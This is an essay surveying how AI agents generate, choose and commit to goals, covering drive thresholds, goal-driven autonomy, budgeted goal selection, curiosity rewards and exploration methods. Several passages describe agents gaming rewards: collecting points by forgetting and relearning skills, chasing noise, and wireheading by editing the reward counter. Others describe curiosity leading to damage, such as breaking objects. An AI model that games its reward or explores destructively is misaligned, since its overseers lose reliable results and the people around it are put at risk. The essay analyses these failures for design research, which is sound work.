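Hawes's *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) divides the work into three stages. The designer encodes the agent's drives, or needs. The agent generates particular goals from those drives and the current situation, then selects which to act on. For example, a household robot might have a drive to keep the house tidy. When it finds dirty plates after dinner, it generates the goal of having them clean, and must then choose between washing them and charging its battery.

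Liu and Schubert replied to Hawes in their 2015 article that their framework also provides these functions, but that goals should arise from the rewards and costs an agent projects. An explicit goal is more independent of reward. Once it exists, the agent may keep pursuing it without reassessing its worth.

### Drives that create goals

The simplest way to generate a goal is to wait until a need passes a threshold. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a planetary rover that works this way. A science team can give the rover goals, and its own motivations also create them.

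| Motivation | What it monitors | Threshold | Goal it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge, initially 100 | Below 40 | Recharge |
| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Take a panoramic image |
| Relocalise | Distance since the rover last fixed its position | Above 60 | Fix its position again |
| Communicate data | Free storage, initially 30 | Below 10 | Send images to the lander |

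In Coddington's example, the science team asks for images of two objects. By the time the rover has photographed the first, it has gone 116 units of time without taking a panoramic image, so it creates a goal to take one. The planner fits this goal into the remaining plan. The rover takes the image and drives through waypoint 5 to waypoint 3. There its charge is down to 30, and it creates a goal to recharge.

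The map shows a weakness in this method that Coddington doesn't mention. The rover can pass a place just before it has a goal to use it, and then have to return. It reaches waypoint 5, a recharge point, with a charge of exactly 40. Recharging becomes a goal only when the charge is below 40, so the rover drives on to waypoint 3, where it can determine its position. It arrives after travelling 58 units, just short of the 60 that would create the goal of doing so. Its charge is now below 40, so it has to go back to waypoint 5. That drive takes the distance to 68, so the rover then has to return to waypoint 3.

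Coddington does discuss a more serious problem. The planner has no model of battery use, and it often puts a new goal at the end of the plan. If it did so here, the rover would first drive to waypoint 8 and photograph the second object. That would leave it with a charge of 15, but it would need 20 to return to the charger the way it came.

In a second version, Coddington wrote the thresholds into the preconditions of the rover's actions. The rover may drive only if its charge will be at least 40 when it arrives. At waypoint 5 it would have 30 left after the next drive, so it must recharge before leaving. The same kind of condition makes it fix its position at waypoint 3. This removes both detours but makes planning much harder. One of three planners reported that no plan existed, another stopped without a plan after 30 minutes, and the third found a plan with redundant actions. The rover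 also stops working once it runs out of goals from outside, since recharging and taking panoramic images have become conditions on other tasks. Coddington suggests a compromise in which the planner handles battery and position, where a mistake could leave the rover stuck or lost, while motivations create goals to take and send images.

Motivations can also help an agent choose between goals. Morignot and Hayes-Roth (1995) used them both to generate goals and to choose between them in a mobile office robot, so the needs that produced the robot's own goals also determined when it attended to goals from other people. MADbot has a component for choosing between goals, but Coddington left the method for later work.

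### Goals that come from surprises

A threshold covers only needs the designer foresaw. In goal-driven autonomy, the agent compares what it expected with what it observes. When the two differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal to suit that explanation, and ranks the new goal against its existing ones.

*Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* illustrates this with a naval convoy delivering equipment. When an escort ship detects an unknown vessel, the agent could send the convoy back to port, or hold it in place while the escorts identify the vessel. The agent's explanation of the vessel matters because a stray fishing boat and an enemy submarine call for different responses. An agent that only repaired its plan might find another route to the same destination without checking whether the delivery was still a good idea.

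When something surprises ME, it replans but doesn't try to explain what happened, so it could keep trying to drink a liquid that it wrongly believed was drinkable. A goal-driven autonomy agent could treat the failed drink as a discrepancy, conclude that the liquid was undrinkable, and form the goal of finding something else to drink.

The convoy example comes from *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010), in which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha describe an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). They report that it performed well in a complex simulation and that each of its components contributed. Paisner, Cox and colleagues make a narrower claim for their own version, which beat a less flexible way of handling unexpected events "under certain conditions". They aimed for robustness rather than the best performance on any one task. Robustness seems the right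 standard for the method, since explaining surprises can't help much in a world that has none. Where surprises are common, the agent also needs to tell which ones matter, because some discrepancies, such as a convoy running ten minutes late in a headwind, hardly call for a new goal.

### Choosing a set of goals on a budget

An agent that generates goals freely will soon have more than it can achieve. Planning researchers call this the over-subscription problem. Let u(g) be the worth of goal g, and let π_G be the cheapest plan that achieves every goal in a set G. If the plan costs c(π_G) and the agent can spend at most B, it should choose the set that maximises

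V(G) = Σ u(g) − c(π_G), subject to c(π_G) ≤ B

where the sum covers the goals in G. The cost belongs to the plan as a whole because goals can share steps.

Suppose a rover has a budget of 12 units and three possible targets. Rock A is nearby, is worth 10 points, and takes 6 units to photograph. Rocks B and C, worth 8 and 7 points, are together in a distant valley. Driving there takes 8 units and each photograph takes 1 more, so photographing either rock alone takes 9 units and photographing both takes 10. Rock A is in a different direction, so photographing it shares no steps with photographing B or C.

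| Goals | Worth | Plan cost | Net | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 9 | −1 | Yes |
| C | 7 | 9 | −2 | Yes |
| B and C | 15 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| A and B | 18 | 15 | 3 | No |
| A and C | 17 | 15 | 2 | No |
| A, B and C | 25 | 16 | 9 | No |

Only A is worth pursuing when each goal is judged on its own. But an agent that starts with A has 6 left, which isn't enough to reach the valley, so it ends up with 4 points when it could have had 5.

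These figures hold only if every plan works. Pollock's *Planning Agents* describes the usual correction, which is to discount the value of the goals by the probability of success before comparing it with the expected cost. If every photograph has the same probability p of succeeding and the rover incurs the full cost whether or not it succeeds, the valley is worth 15p − 10 and rock A is worth 10p − 6. The rover should therefore prefer the valley only if p is above 0.8.

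Applying the formula can take a lot of computation. Ten candidate goals can form 1,023 sets, and twenty can form more than a million, each of which needs a plan before the agent can evaluate it. An agent therefore needs a quick way to discard most of them. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) gives each goal a degree of "insistence", a rapid estimate of its importance and urgency. A filter with a variable threshold keeps less insistent goals from taking up attention that the agent needs for something else. Coddington proposed a similar adjustment for MADbot, which would raise its thresholds when the rover was busy and lower them when it was idle.

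Beaudoin and Sloman acknowledge that such a filter can make mistakes. The rocks example shows one kind of mistake that faster or more accurate estimates wouldn't prevent. A filter that judged each goal by its net value would reject B and C before the agent could consider them together.

ME would avoid this error if the valley were within its lookahead, because it adds up rewards along a whole sequence of actions. A drive and two photographs are three actions, which is how far ME looked ahead in the 2015 experiments. If the drive alone took three actions, ME would count the penalty for driving but not the rewards for the photographs. An explicit goal helps here because a planner that already has the goal of photographing B can work backwards from it, however many steps away it is.

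Researchers have built several robots that select goals. *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management* (2010) describes one that explored unknown rooms and identified what kind each was. Its builders compared it with a version that lacked the framework and concluded that robots of this kind should have a goal management framework. Wyatt, Hanheide and colleagues added a system for choosing quickly between knowledge-gathering goals. They expected it to become necessary as robots became able to find many gaps in their knowledge.

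### The butler on the island

An agent may also find that none of its assigned goals apply any more. In a 2024 experiment by Addison, in *la VIDA*, a household robot named Alfred loses its client family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar island, fully charged, with no clothes to wash and no floor to vacuum.

Addison gave Alfred a motivation system based on theories of human psychology, with numerical scores for five personality traits and ten values. Alfred scores 0.9 for conscientiousness and 1.0 for achievement, for instance, but −1.0 for hedonism. Alfred ranks possible goals partly by how well they match this profile, and it records how each type of goal has turned out. On the island, it picks its goals from a library that Addison wrote by hand.

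Addison compared agents with and without the motivation system, averaging 100 runs of up to seven goals each. The motivated agent collected more utility overall, but the two agents were in different worlds with different goals available. The agent without the system stayed in the family home, where it could clean, maintain itself and recharge, while the motivated agent was on the island, where it could also cook, farm and explore.

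| Goal | Utility | At home | On the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | No | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | No | Yes |
| Maintain itself | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean an area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | No | Yes |
| Recharge | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The three goals at home are worth 9 points on average, and the six on the island are worth 11. An agent with no motivation system that chose goals at random and always succeeded would therefore expect 63 points from seven goals at home and 77 from seven on the island. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests that the starting values may explain them. The difference in the available goals is a more basic problem, because further runs with the same two worlds wouldn't remove it. Testing whether the motivation system helps would require putting both agents on the island with the same six goals.

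Even then, utility would be an odd measure of success. Alfred is supposed to balance a goal's usefulness against its fit with his values, so an agent that ranked goals by usefulness alone would probably score higher. The motivation system might still be worth having if it made Alfred more persistent or kept him from doing things his owners would object to, but the experiment doesn't compare the agents on either.

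### Committing to a goal

Belief-desire-intention agents distinguish desires, the goals they might pursue, from intentions, the plans they have settled on. They treat a goal differently once they have chosen it, just as somebody who has decided to fly to Los Angeles stops comparing destinations and starts looking at flight times. *robo-CAMAL* (Davis and Gwatkin, 2010) combined this architecture with a model of motivation to control a robot.

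An agent has to keep track of the goals it has committed to. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (2010) distinguishes goals to perform an activity, achieve a state or maintain a state, and specifies how an agent can drop, abort, suspend or resume them. These details matter because a half-finished plan can leave things worse than before. For example, a robot that gives up on cooking pasta should turn off the stove. If it only suspends the cooking to answer the door, it has to remember which step it was on and check whether the water has boiled away when it returns.

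Maintenance goals need their own treatment because, unlike a goal such as recharging, they are never finished. A robot with the goal of keeping its battery charged can only stop working on that goal until the charge runs low.

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) hypothesises that people and animals work in a similar way, selecting a goal in one phase and pursuing it in another. This contrasts with models in which behaviour simply reflects past rewards and punishments. If the hypothesis is right, there is good reason to select goals carefully, since an animal that is hard to distract from a bad goal will suffer the consequences for longer.

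### The price of changing one's mind

Liu and Schubert's agent, ME, replans after every action so that it can switch to something better whenever it appears. Defenders of commitment object that reconsidering takes time and attention, and that an agent that keeps reconsidering may finish nothing. Coddington warns that a rover shouldn't "thrash" by replanning at every small change, though it must still react in time.

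A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose each reconsideration costs c points. At every step there is a probability q that a better opportunity appears, and the agent loses d points for each step it takes to notice. If it reconsiders every n steps, an opportunity waits (n − 1)/2 steps on average, so the loss per step is roughly

c/n + qd(n − 1)/2

This is smallest when n is about √(2c/(qd)). With c = 2, d = 1 and q = 0.1, the best interval is about six steps. Reconsidering at every step would lose 2 points per step, compared with about 0.6 at the best interval. If opportunities were ten times as frequent, the agent should reconsider every second step.

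In ME's world, c is effectively zero because the reward rule subtracts nothing for a search and the simulated world apparently waits while ME thinks. Continual replanning can then hardly do worse than commitment, so the experiments with ME don't test the objection. Liu and Schubert's agent needed nearly 4 seconds for each move on the four-disk Towers of Hanoi, a delay that would matter for a physical robot in traffic. They also didn't compare ME with a committed agent that could drop a bad goal, which their single-goal agent couldn't do.

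ME's freedom is also limited because it searches only when an action ends, which commits it to its current action but not to what comes after. For example, only a fire can interrupt ME's sleep, so a user who asks a question while it sleeps has to wait, however large the reward for answering.

An agent can reconsider its goals often without switching often. Suppose the rover has set out for rock A, which is worth 10 points, and has already spent 2 of the 6 points the trip costs. Finishing the trip now brings a net 6 points, because only 4 points of cost remain, while the valley still offers at most 5. The rover should carry on, although the valley was the better choice at the start. Each step towards a goal lowers the remaining cost, so an agent that compares its options correctly tends to finish what it began, even without a separate rule for sticking to its plans.

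But if the rover's estimates are off by a point or two in either direction, the valley will sometimes look better than rock A and sometimes worse, and the rover may turn round several times. A common remedy is to switch only when the new goal is better by some margin. With a margin of 3, this rover would rarely turn back, but it would also pass up real improvements of 1 or 2 points. Better estimates would help too, but MADbot went back and forth between waypoints 3 and 5 even with exact measurements, because its thresholds ignored where the rover was.

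Pollock suggests making plans easier to keep by leaving details open. A person may plan to do something this afternoon, but rarely at 3:07:13. If the exact time is open, and often the order of the steps as well, the person can fit in something new without abandoning anything. Pollock thinks new goals should disrupt existing plans as little as possible, and he sees this as the main virtue of plans that specify no more than necessary. This partly addresses the worry about missed opportunities, since a flexible plan leaves room for many of them. It doesn't help when a new goal conflicts with the plan's purpose, so the convoy still has to decide whether to deliver the equipment.

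An agent can also be too committed and persist with a goal that no longer makes sense. It can avoid the clearest cases by dropping a goal once it is achieved or has become impossible. A harder case is a goal that the agent could still achieve but no longer has a reason to pursue.

### Goals that outlive their reasons

Most goals in a long plan are means to something else. A person works to earn money, earns money to buy food, and buys food to eat. If a friend brings dinner, there is no longer a reason to go to the shop, but an agent that stores "buy food" as an independent goal may still go.

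This problem is especially clear in Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which derives goals by inference, much as it derives beliefs. If it has the goal of eating and believes that having money leads to eating, it can derive the goal of having money, and from that the goal of working. Each goal has a degree of desirability, which depends on the goal it came from and on how strongly the system believes in the connection. Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough time or memory to consider everything, so NARS attends to some goals more than others and forgets some.

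A derived goal can therefore remain active after the goal it came from has faded. Wang compares this to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy, as when a retired sailor still longs for the sea, though he once sailed only to earn a living. A derived goal can also conflict with the original goal, so an agent that came to want money in order to eat might skip meals to earn more.

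This is partly an advantage. A system that had to trace each goal back to its origin before acting would spend much of its time doing so, and some acquired goals turn out to be useful in ways their origin didn't suggest. But a designer can't predict which goals the system will pursue by looking only at the ones it started with.

ME starts each search from the reward rule and carries over no earlier goal, so it seems to avoid pursuing a derived goal after the parent goal is gone. But the reward rule includes points for intermediate steps, such as asking whether the pizza is edible, and ME earns these points even if it never buys one. They have the same weakness as a derived goal without its parent, except that ME can't drop them.

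*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) extends the chain to the people who use a robot and their purposes, meaning what they want from it. The robot represents these purposes as desires, which don't depend on a particular setting, and then forms specific goals for the place it is in. A desire can misrepresent the purpose, or a goal can fail to fit the desire. If the owner wants a tidy room but the robot has acquired a desire for a bare floor, it might throw the shoes out instead of putting them away. Both actions would satisfy the desire, so checking the goal against the desire wouldn't reveal the mistake.

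Within the agent, the obvious safeguard is to record which goal each subgoal serves and drop the subgoal when that goal ends. A subgoal may serve more than one goal, as when buying food also serves the goal of feeding a guest, so the agent must keep it until every reason for it has gone. This works well when reasons end abruptly, as when a friend turns up with dinner. In a system like NARS, a reason can weaken gradually as the evidence changes, so there may be no clear moment to drop the subgoal.

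## Curiosity as a source of goals

An agent that gets its goals only from needs, surprises and users will sometimes have none. For example, a robot with a full battery, a tidy room and no orders has nothing to do. Intrinsic motivation, which is reward that an agent computes from its own learning or experience, gives the robot a reason to act anyway. This reward can be based on the novelty of what the agent sees or an improvement in its predictions.

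*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses a definition under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what they mean. Relieving hunger does not qualify, even though hunger arises inside the agent, because the reward depends on the state of the body, regardless of what the agent has learned. ME's points for reading unknown facts come close to meeting the definition.

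Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason for such rewards. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents usually write a new reward function for each problem. Singh and colleagues wanted a motivational system that could stay the same from one problem to the next, so that an agent could build up skills before anyone knew what they would be for. If the agent also has an outside task, it can add the two kinds of reward:

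r = r_ext + β r_int

Here r_ext is the reward for the task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts.

### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

Suppose the agent predicts that it will observe ô and then observes o. Three common intrinsic rewards are

- novelty = the distance from o to the most similar observation in memory
- prediction error = ‖o − ô‖²
- learning progress = e_old − e_new

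where e_old is the agent's prediction error before it last updated its model and e_new is the error afterwards. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, dates systems with a reward for prediction error to 1990 and systems with a reward for progress to 1991.

Schmidhuber defines progress in terms of compression. An agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves. A file of a thousand random bits takes about a thousand bits to store, however long the agent studies it. A file that repeats "01" five hundred times also takes a thousand bits at first, but might take only 20 once the agent notices the pattern. The agent then receives a reward of 980 bits, and no further reward from that file. Schmidhuber regards Newton's law of gravity as a discovery of this kind, because a short formula replaced long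 records of falling objects.

These rewards all concern what an agent knows. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises a typology of computational approaches from Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007). The typology distinguishes knowledge-based rewards from competence-based ones, which depend on what the agent can do. If P(g) is the agent's probability of achieving goal g, its progress on that goal is P_now(g) − P_before(g). An agent rewarded for progress practises goals at which it is improving quickly and leaves alone those that are too easy or too hard. Curiosity then determines which goals the agent sets itself, as well as adding points to its plans.

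### A screen of random noise

Suppose an agent is in a room with a puzzle box and a television. Its error in predicting the box halves with every visit. The television shows a brightness of 1, 2 or 3 at random, so the best prediction is always 2. The squared error is then 1, 0 or 1, which averages about 0.67 and never improves.

| Visit | Box: error | Box: progress | Screen: average error | Screen: average progress |
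|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the box for four visits and then keeps watching the television forever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for progress gets no reward from the screen on average, so it stays with the box until it has almost nothing left to learn about it, and then looks for something else. Schmidhuber makes the same argument about a screen of white noise, and adds that a permanently dark room is just as boring because the agent can already predict it.

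This reply works only if the agent can measure its progress accurately. On any single visit to the screen, the error is either 1 or 0. If the agent subtracts the latest error from the previous one, it gets +1 two times in nine, −1 two times in nine, and 0 otherwise. By the sixth visit to the box, the agent's real progress there is 0.25, so a chance +1 from the screen is four times as large. These readings cancel in the long run if the agent counts losses as well as gains. If it counts only gains, it earns an average of 2/9 of a point per visit to the screen forever. If it takes the absolute value of the change, as some methods do to detect forgetting, it earns an average of 4/9.

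Averaging reduces the false absolute progress, but slowly. If the agent compares the average error over 100 visits with the average over the next 100, the false progress drops to about 0.05, but the agent needs all 200 visits to learn that the screen isn't worth watching.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tackle this problem with a second neural network. The first network predicts the next observation. The second learns how large the first network's error was, on average, before its latest update. The reward is this expected old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Hou and colleagues prove that if the agent used a single sample of the old error instead, the reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something. They call their reward a "monotone indicator" of the information gained, but they prove only that it is at least a fixed multiple of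 the information gain and that each is zero when the other is. The proof also assumes noise of a simple, regular kind.

The experiments support the method most clearly where there is noise. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the method's rewards for predictable and random sequences both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A competing method that estimates how much of its error is unavoidable took about 400 steps. A third method, which rewards dissimilar observations, kept giving higher rewards to the random sequences throughout the test.

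In another test, the agent drove a simulated car on a hill and could choose an action that froze the car and showed random readings. Without that action, the new method visited 76.5% of the possible states, which put it fifth out of seven. Adding the action reduced its coverage only to 67.0%, the highest of the seven. Coverage fell from 91.2% to 61.0% for a method based on disagreement between several models. It fell from 90.9% to 12.8% for a method that measures prediction error only for things the agent can control, presumably because the agent controlled when the noise appeared. Each method had only five runs, and the new method's results varied widely between them, so its six-point lead under noise is uncertain, though its smaller loss compared with the weakest rivals is more convincing.

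A reward for progress can also prevent reward cycles like those in ME's world. Successive improvements on one task add up to the first error minus the last. Like changes in a potential, they cancel around a loop, so an agent that forgets a skill and relearns it loses as many points as it regains. But this holds only if the agent also loses points for skills that fade while it does something else. Methods that measure progress only on the current activity don't subtract those points. An agent could then alternate between two skills, forgetting each while practising the other, and collect points for relearning both.

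### Practising until bored

Singh and colleagues tested intrinsic reward in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey makes frightened sounds if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. An agent starting from scratch needs 14 actions to trigger these sounds, partly because it needs light to find the block that starts the music.

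The designers specified that changes in light and sound are interesting. The first time such an event happens, the agent starts to learn a skill for bringing it about and a model that predicts it. Each time the event happens, the agent receives

r_int = c × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that its model gave to the event and c is a constant. At first P is low, so the agent keeps trying to repeat the event. As it practises, its skill and its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. Singh and colleagues describe this as getting bored.

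The agent learned to switch the light on and off first, and to frighten the monkey last. It kept using the light switch after the reward had faded, because light was a step towards music. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned the harder ones relatively quickly. But the reward is still a form of prediction error, so if the light flickered at random, P would never get close to 1, and the agent would keep receiving reward for an event it couldn't bring about.

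The skills resemble the operators of a symbolic planner. Each has a set of states in which it can start, a condition that ends it, and a model of where it leads. The agent can therefore plan with whole skills. It can turn the light on, turn the music on, turn the light off and ring the bell in four steps instead of 14. However, the model describes specific states of one room. An operator with variables would apply to any lamp in any room, which is why some researchers have combined curiosity with logical planning.

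### Goal-literal babbling

*GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns operators by setting itself goals. The name stands for goal-literal babbling, where a literal is a single logical statement or its negation. The agent can see everything in its world and knows which predicates and actions exist, but not what the actions do. It is given no goal or reward. It repeats four steps.

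1. It proposes a goal at random, usually one or two literals that have never been true together in any state it has seen. It also picks an action to try once it gets there. It discards goals that its current model rules out or says no action can affect.
2. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal according to the rules it has learned so far. If it finds no plan for any of 100 proposals, it takes a random action.
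3. It carries out the plan and then the extra action.
4. It records what happened and revises its rules if they predicted something else.

One example is a grid of rooms with locked doors and keys. The agent begins with a model in which actions have no effects, so no goal seems achievable and it moves at random. After one successful move, it concludes that it can move anywhere. Later it sets itself the goal of reaching a key and then picking it up. It does this and learns what picking up does. Then it tries to walk into a locked room, fails, and learns that it can enter only unlocked rooms.

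Chitnis and colleagues argue that when an agent plans with a model full of mistakes, a failed plan is useful because it shows the agent where the model is wrong. The harmful mistakes are those that make an achievable goal look impossible, since the agent then never tries to reach it. The agent's random actions are meant to get it out of this situation.

Chitnis and colleagues also prove that the agent's model eventually becomes correct under certain conditions. The agent can propose each goal only a limited number of times, because it either reaches the goal, which is then no longer new, or learns that its plan won't work. When it runs out of goals, it acts at random forever, and the proof assumes that random behaviour keeps returning it to every reachable state. The guarantee therefore depends on these final random actions and doesn't imply that the method is fast.

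Chitnis and colleagues tested GLIB's speed against five other practical methods of exploration in six simulated domains, with ten runs each. They then gave the agents planning problems with goals longer than any GLIB could have proposed. One of the two versions of GLIB did best in every domain. In the world of keys and doors, GLIB needed up to 100 times less data than the others, because an agent that sets itself distant goals gets through bottlenecks that random or cautious exploration rarely passes. GLIB also took about 0.2 seconds per step there, compared with 1.1 seconds for REX, an earlier method that plans its exploration.

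A goal can be general, such as "be somewhere with a key", or particular, such as "be at location 3-3". General goals worked better in five of the six domains. In the sixth, a driver travels between cities and may get a flat tyre. There, the agent using general goals saw nearly every general combination within a few steps and had no new goals left to propose, while the agent using particular goals could still set out for cities it hadn't visited.

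GLIB's agent can correct its operators, which ME can't, but it has no use for what it learns until someone gives it a problem. An agent could use GLIB to learn what actions do and ME's search to decide which are worth doing.

GLIB doesn't extend easily to larger worlds. In *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested it in a simulated kitchen with up to 2,523 possible actions, where baking two soufflés can take more than 26 steps. Its performance fell sharply. GLIB depends on random actions to first discover what an action can do. If only one of 2,523 actions is right at each step, an agent acting at random gets two right in a row about once in 6.4 million attempts.

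Feng and colleagues improved on it in two ways. They began with demonstrations of every important effect, then chose goals that would expose errors in the preconditions. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it can drink only at the plaza should try drinking somewhere else, and one that wrongly believes it can drink anything should try something undrinkable. With both changes, the agent learned the kitchen's rules reliably. But both used an oracle that already knew those rules, so the results show more about which experiences an agent needs than about how it could find them alone. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models might supply the demonstrations and help choose the goals.

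GLIB also depends on people for its symbols. For its robot experiment, Chitnis and colleagues wrote the program that turned the positions of blocks into statements such as "the blue block is on the table". The agent could set itself the goal of holding the blue block, but it couldn't create a predicate for something its designers had left out.

### Agents that choose or invent tasks in language

Goals in ordinary language can describe almost anything, so the agent has to decide which of a very large number are worth practising. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use learning progress for this. Their agent is a small language model that acts in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick things up and grow plants and animals. A second copy of the model learns to estimate the agent's probability of success on each goal. If C_now(g) and C_before(g) are its present and earlier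 estimates for goal g, the agent practises goals in proportion to

|C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

plus some random choices. The absolute value sends the agent back to goals that it is forgetting. The agent's own reward still comes only from achieving the goal, so it has no incentive to forget on purpose.

The experiment used 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. For instance, "grow a lion" is impossible if there is no water for the plants that the lion's prey would eat. Only 25 of the goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. An agent that picked every goal equally often would spend about 500 of its 500,000 training episodes on those 25.

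The table shows how far the estimates for goals outside the training set were from the agent's real success rate. One rival method tracks each goal separately, and another tracks groups of goals that an expert has defined.

| Type of goal | Number in training | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 800 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
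| Grow a herbivore | 175 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 25 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The method that treats goals separately estimates a success rate of zero for any unseen goal. This estimate was right for carnivores only because the method's agent never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN gives better estimates for other goals because the language model represents similar sentences similarly, so practice at growing one plant also changes the estimate for another. It was the only method without expert groups whose agent reached 90% success on every type of goal. With expert groups, the agent learned even faster, partly because the expert had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could easily avoid.

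Gaven and colleagues warn against applying these findings to open-ended learning in the real world. They used a model with 248 million parameters in a simple world without random events, so the experiment doesn't test the agent against anything like the television. The agent also chose what to practise from a list the experimenters had written, rather than inventing its own goals.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes its own tasks. Each task concerns a short program, an input and the output. The model looks at earlier examples and proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The system keeps the task only if the program is valid, passes a safety check and gives the same output every time. For one type of task, the model instead takes a program the system has already accepted and writes new inputs and a description for it.

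Running the program provides a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. The check for determinism also avoids the noisy television problem by rejecting programs that print random numbers, which would make endlessly difficult but useless exercises. This check suits programs because a computer can run them twice from the same starting point, whereas a robot can't return its surroundings to an earlier state to see whether the same thing happens again.

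When an agent has no task or training signal, its choices may reveal tendencies left by its earlier training. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave language-model agents a persistent memory and a loop that fed their own output back to them, and let them run without an assigned task. Across 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, the agents fell into three patterns: producing projects over many cycles, investigating their own thought processes, and developing theories about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

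Szeider presents the results as a baseline for predicting what agents do when their task is unclear or they run for a long time. Eighteen runs over six models, an average of three each, are few for that purpose. Even if every model chose among the patterns at random, there would be about a 14% chance that at least two of the six each repeated a single pattern in all their runs. The findings also don't show that these agents were curious in the sense of seeking reward for learning. A model trained on human writing may produce a project or an essay about its own nature because such texts are a likely continuation when it has no other task.

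### Exploration that can't be undone

Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity into agents on the assumption that explaining the past better can only help. He acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". This danger exists whatever the agent explores.

Seeking novelty can lead an agent to cause damage. GLIB proposes only goals that have never been true, so in a house where nothing has broken, "the piano is broken" remains a possible goal as long as the piano works. A reward for learning progress doesn't exclude this goal either, because an agent that has never seen anything break will learn something from the first breakage. Feng and colleagues' method for correcting preconditions has a similar problem, because the most informative way to test the rule that an agent can drink anything is to have it drink something it shouldn't.

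The published experiments with GLIB avoid lasting damage by starting a new episode, with everything intact, after at most 25 steps. In one domain, Exploding Blocks, each contact may destroy an object for the rest of the episode. If the risk were 10% per contact, a block would have about a 7% chance of surviving 25 contacts. The proof that GLIB learns a correct model also relies on these resets, because without them random behaviour would not keep returning to states with unbroken blocks.

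A penalty for damage affects the agent's plans only if the agent can foresee the damage. Suppose it would earn 7 points for what it learns by lifting a vase, but has a 5% chance of dropping the vase and losing 500 points. Lifting the vase then loses 18 points on average, but an agent that doesn't know vases can break expects to gain 7. A designer could write the rules for dangerous actions by hand, as Liu and Schubert did for all of ME's actions, and leave the agent to discover the rest, but this protects only against dangers the designer thought of.

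The agent could also stay close to what it knows. Chitnis and colleagues suggest combining GLIB with REX, so that the agent makes long plans but only through parts of the world where it trusts its model. Their aim is more efficient exploration, but this should also reduce accidents on the way to a goal. However, the agent learns most where its model is unreliable, so a rule strict enough to prevent every accident would also prevent most discoveries. I think it is better to let an agent explore freely in simulation and require much stronger grounds before it tries something new with real objects. Even so, a simulation can teach it only about the kinds of breakage that somebody has programmed.

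### Curiosity with a purpose

Even a robot that explores harmlessly may spend its time on things that nobody needs. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* addresses this by giving the robot desires that represent its users' purposes and direct both its exploration and its choice of goals. A robot meant to keep a room tidy would then practise picking up toys and ignore the curtain cords. The framework also has to settle conflicts between desires. For example, a robot that should both clean the floor and let a baby sleep needs a way to decide when to vacuum.

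*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) proposes a robot architecture built on this idea. A person states a purpose aloud, and the robot converts the speech to text and identifies the objects in front of it. A language model then selects the relevant objects, and the robot directs its exploration towards them. If only three of twenty objects are relevant, the robot has three pairs of objects to try using together instead of 190.

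Such a filter also gives some protection against damage, because a robot learning to sort toys has less reason to touch a vase. It does not protect the relevant objects. If the purpose is to set the table, the glasses are relevant, and dropping one is still a new experience. The designer would have to tell the robot which objects to explore and what it may do with each one.

A narrow purpose can also exclude knowledge that would be useful later. ME asked guru about the juice long before it could plan to drink it, and wouldn't have done so if its designers had limited its questions to what its current plan required. How tightly designers should limit an agent's curiosity therefore depends on how well they can predict what it will need to know. A robot that has to help in an unfamiliar home, for example, will need more freedom to explore than one that only sorts parcels.

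## Agents that can change their own reward

ME can't access the program that counts its points. An agent that could might wirehead, that is, raise its reward directly without doing what its designers wanted. In the classic experiment, published in 1954, Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became so addicted to pressing the button for the current that they forgot to eat and sleep.

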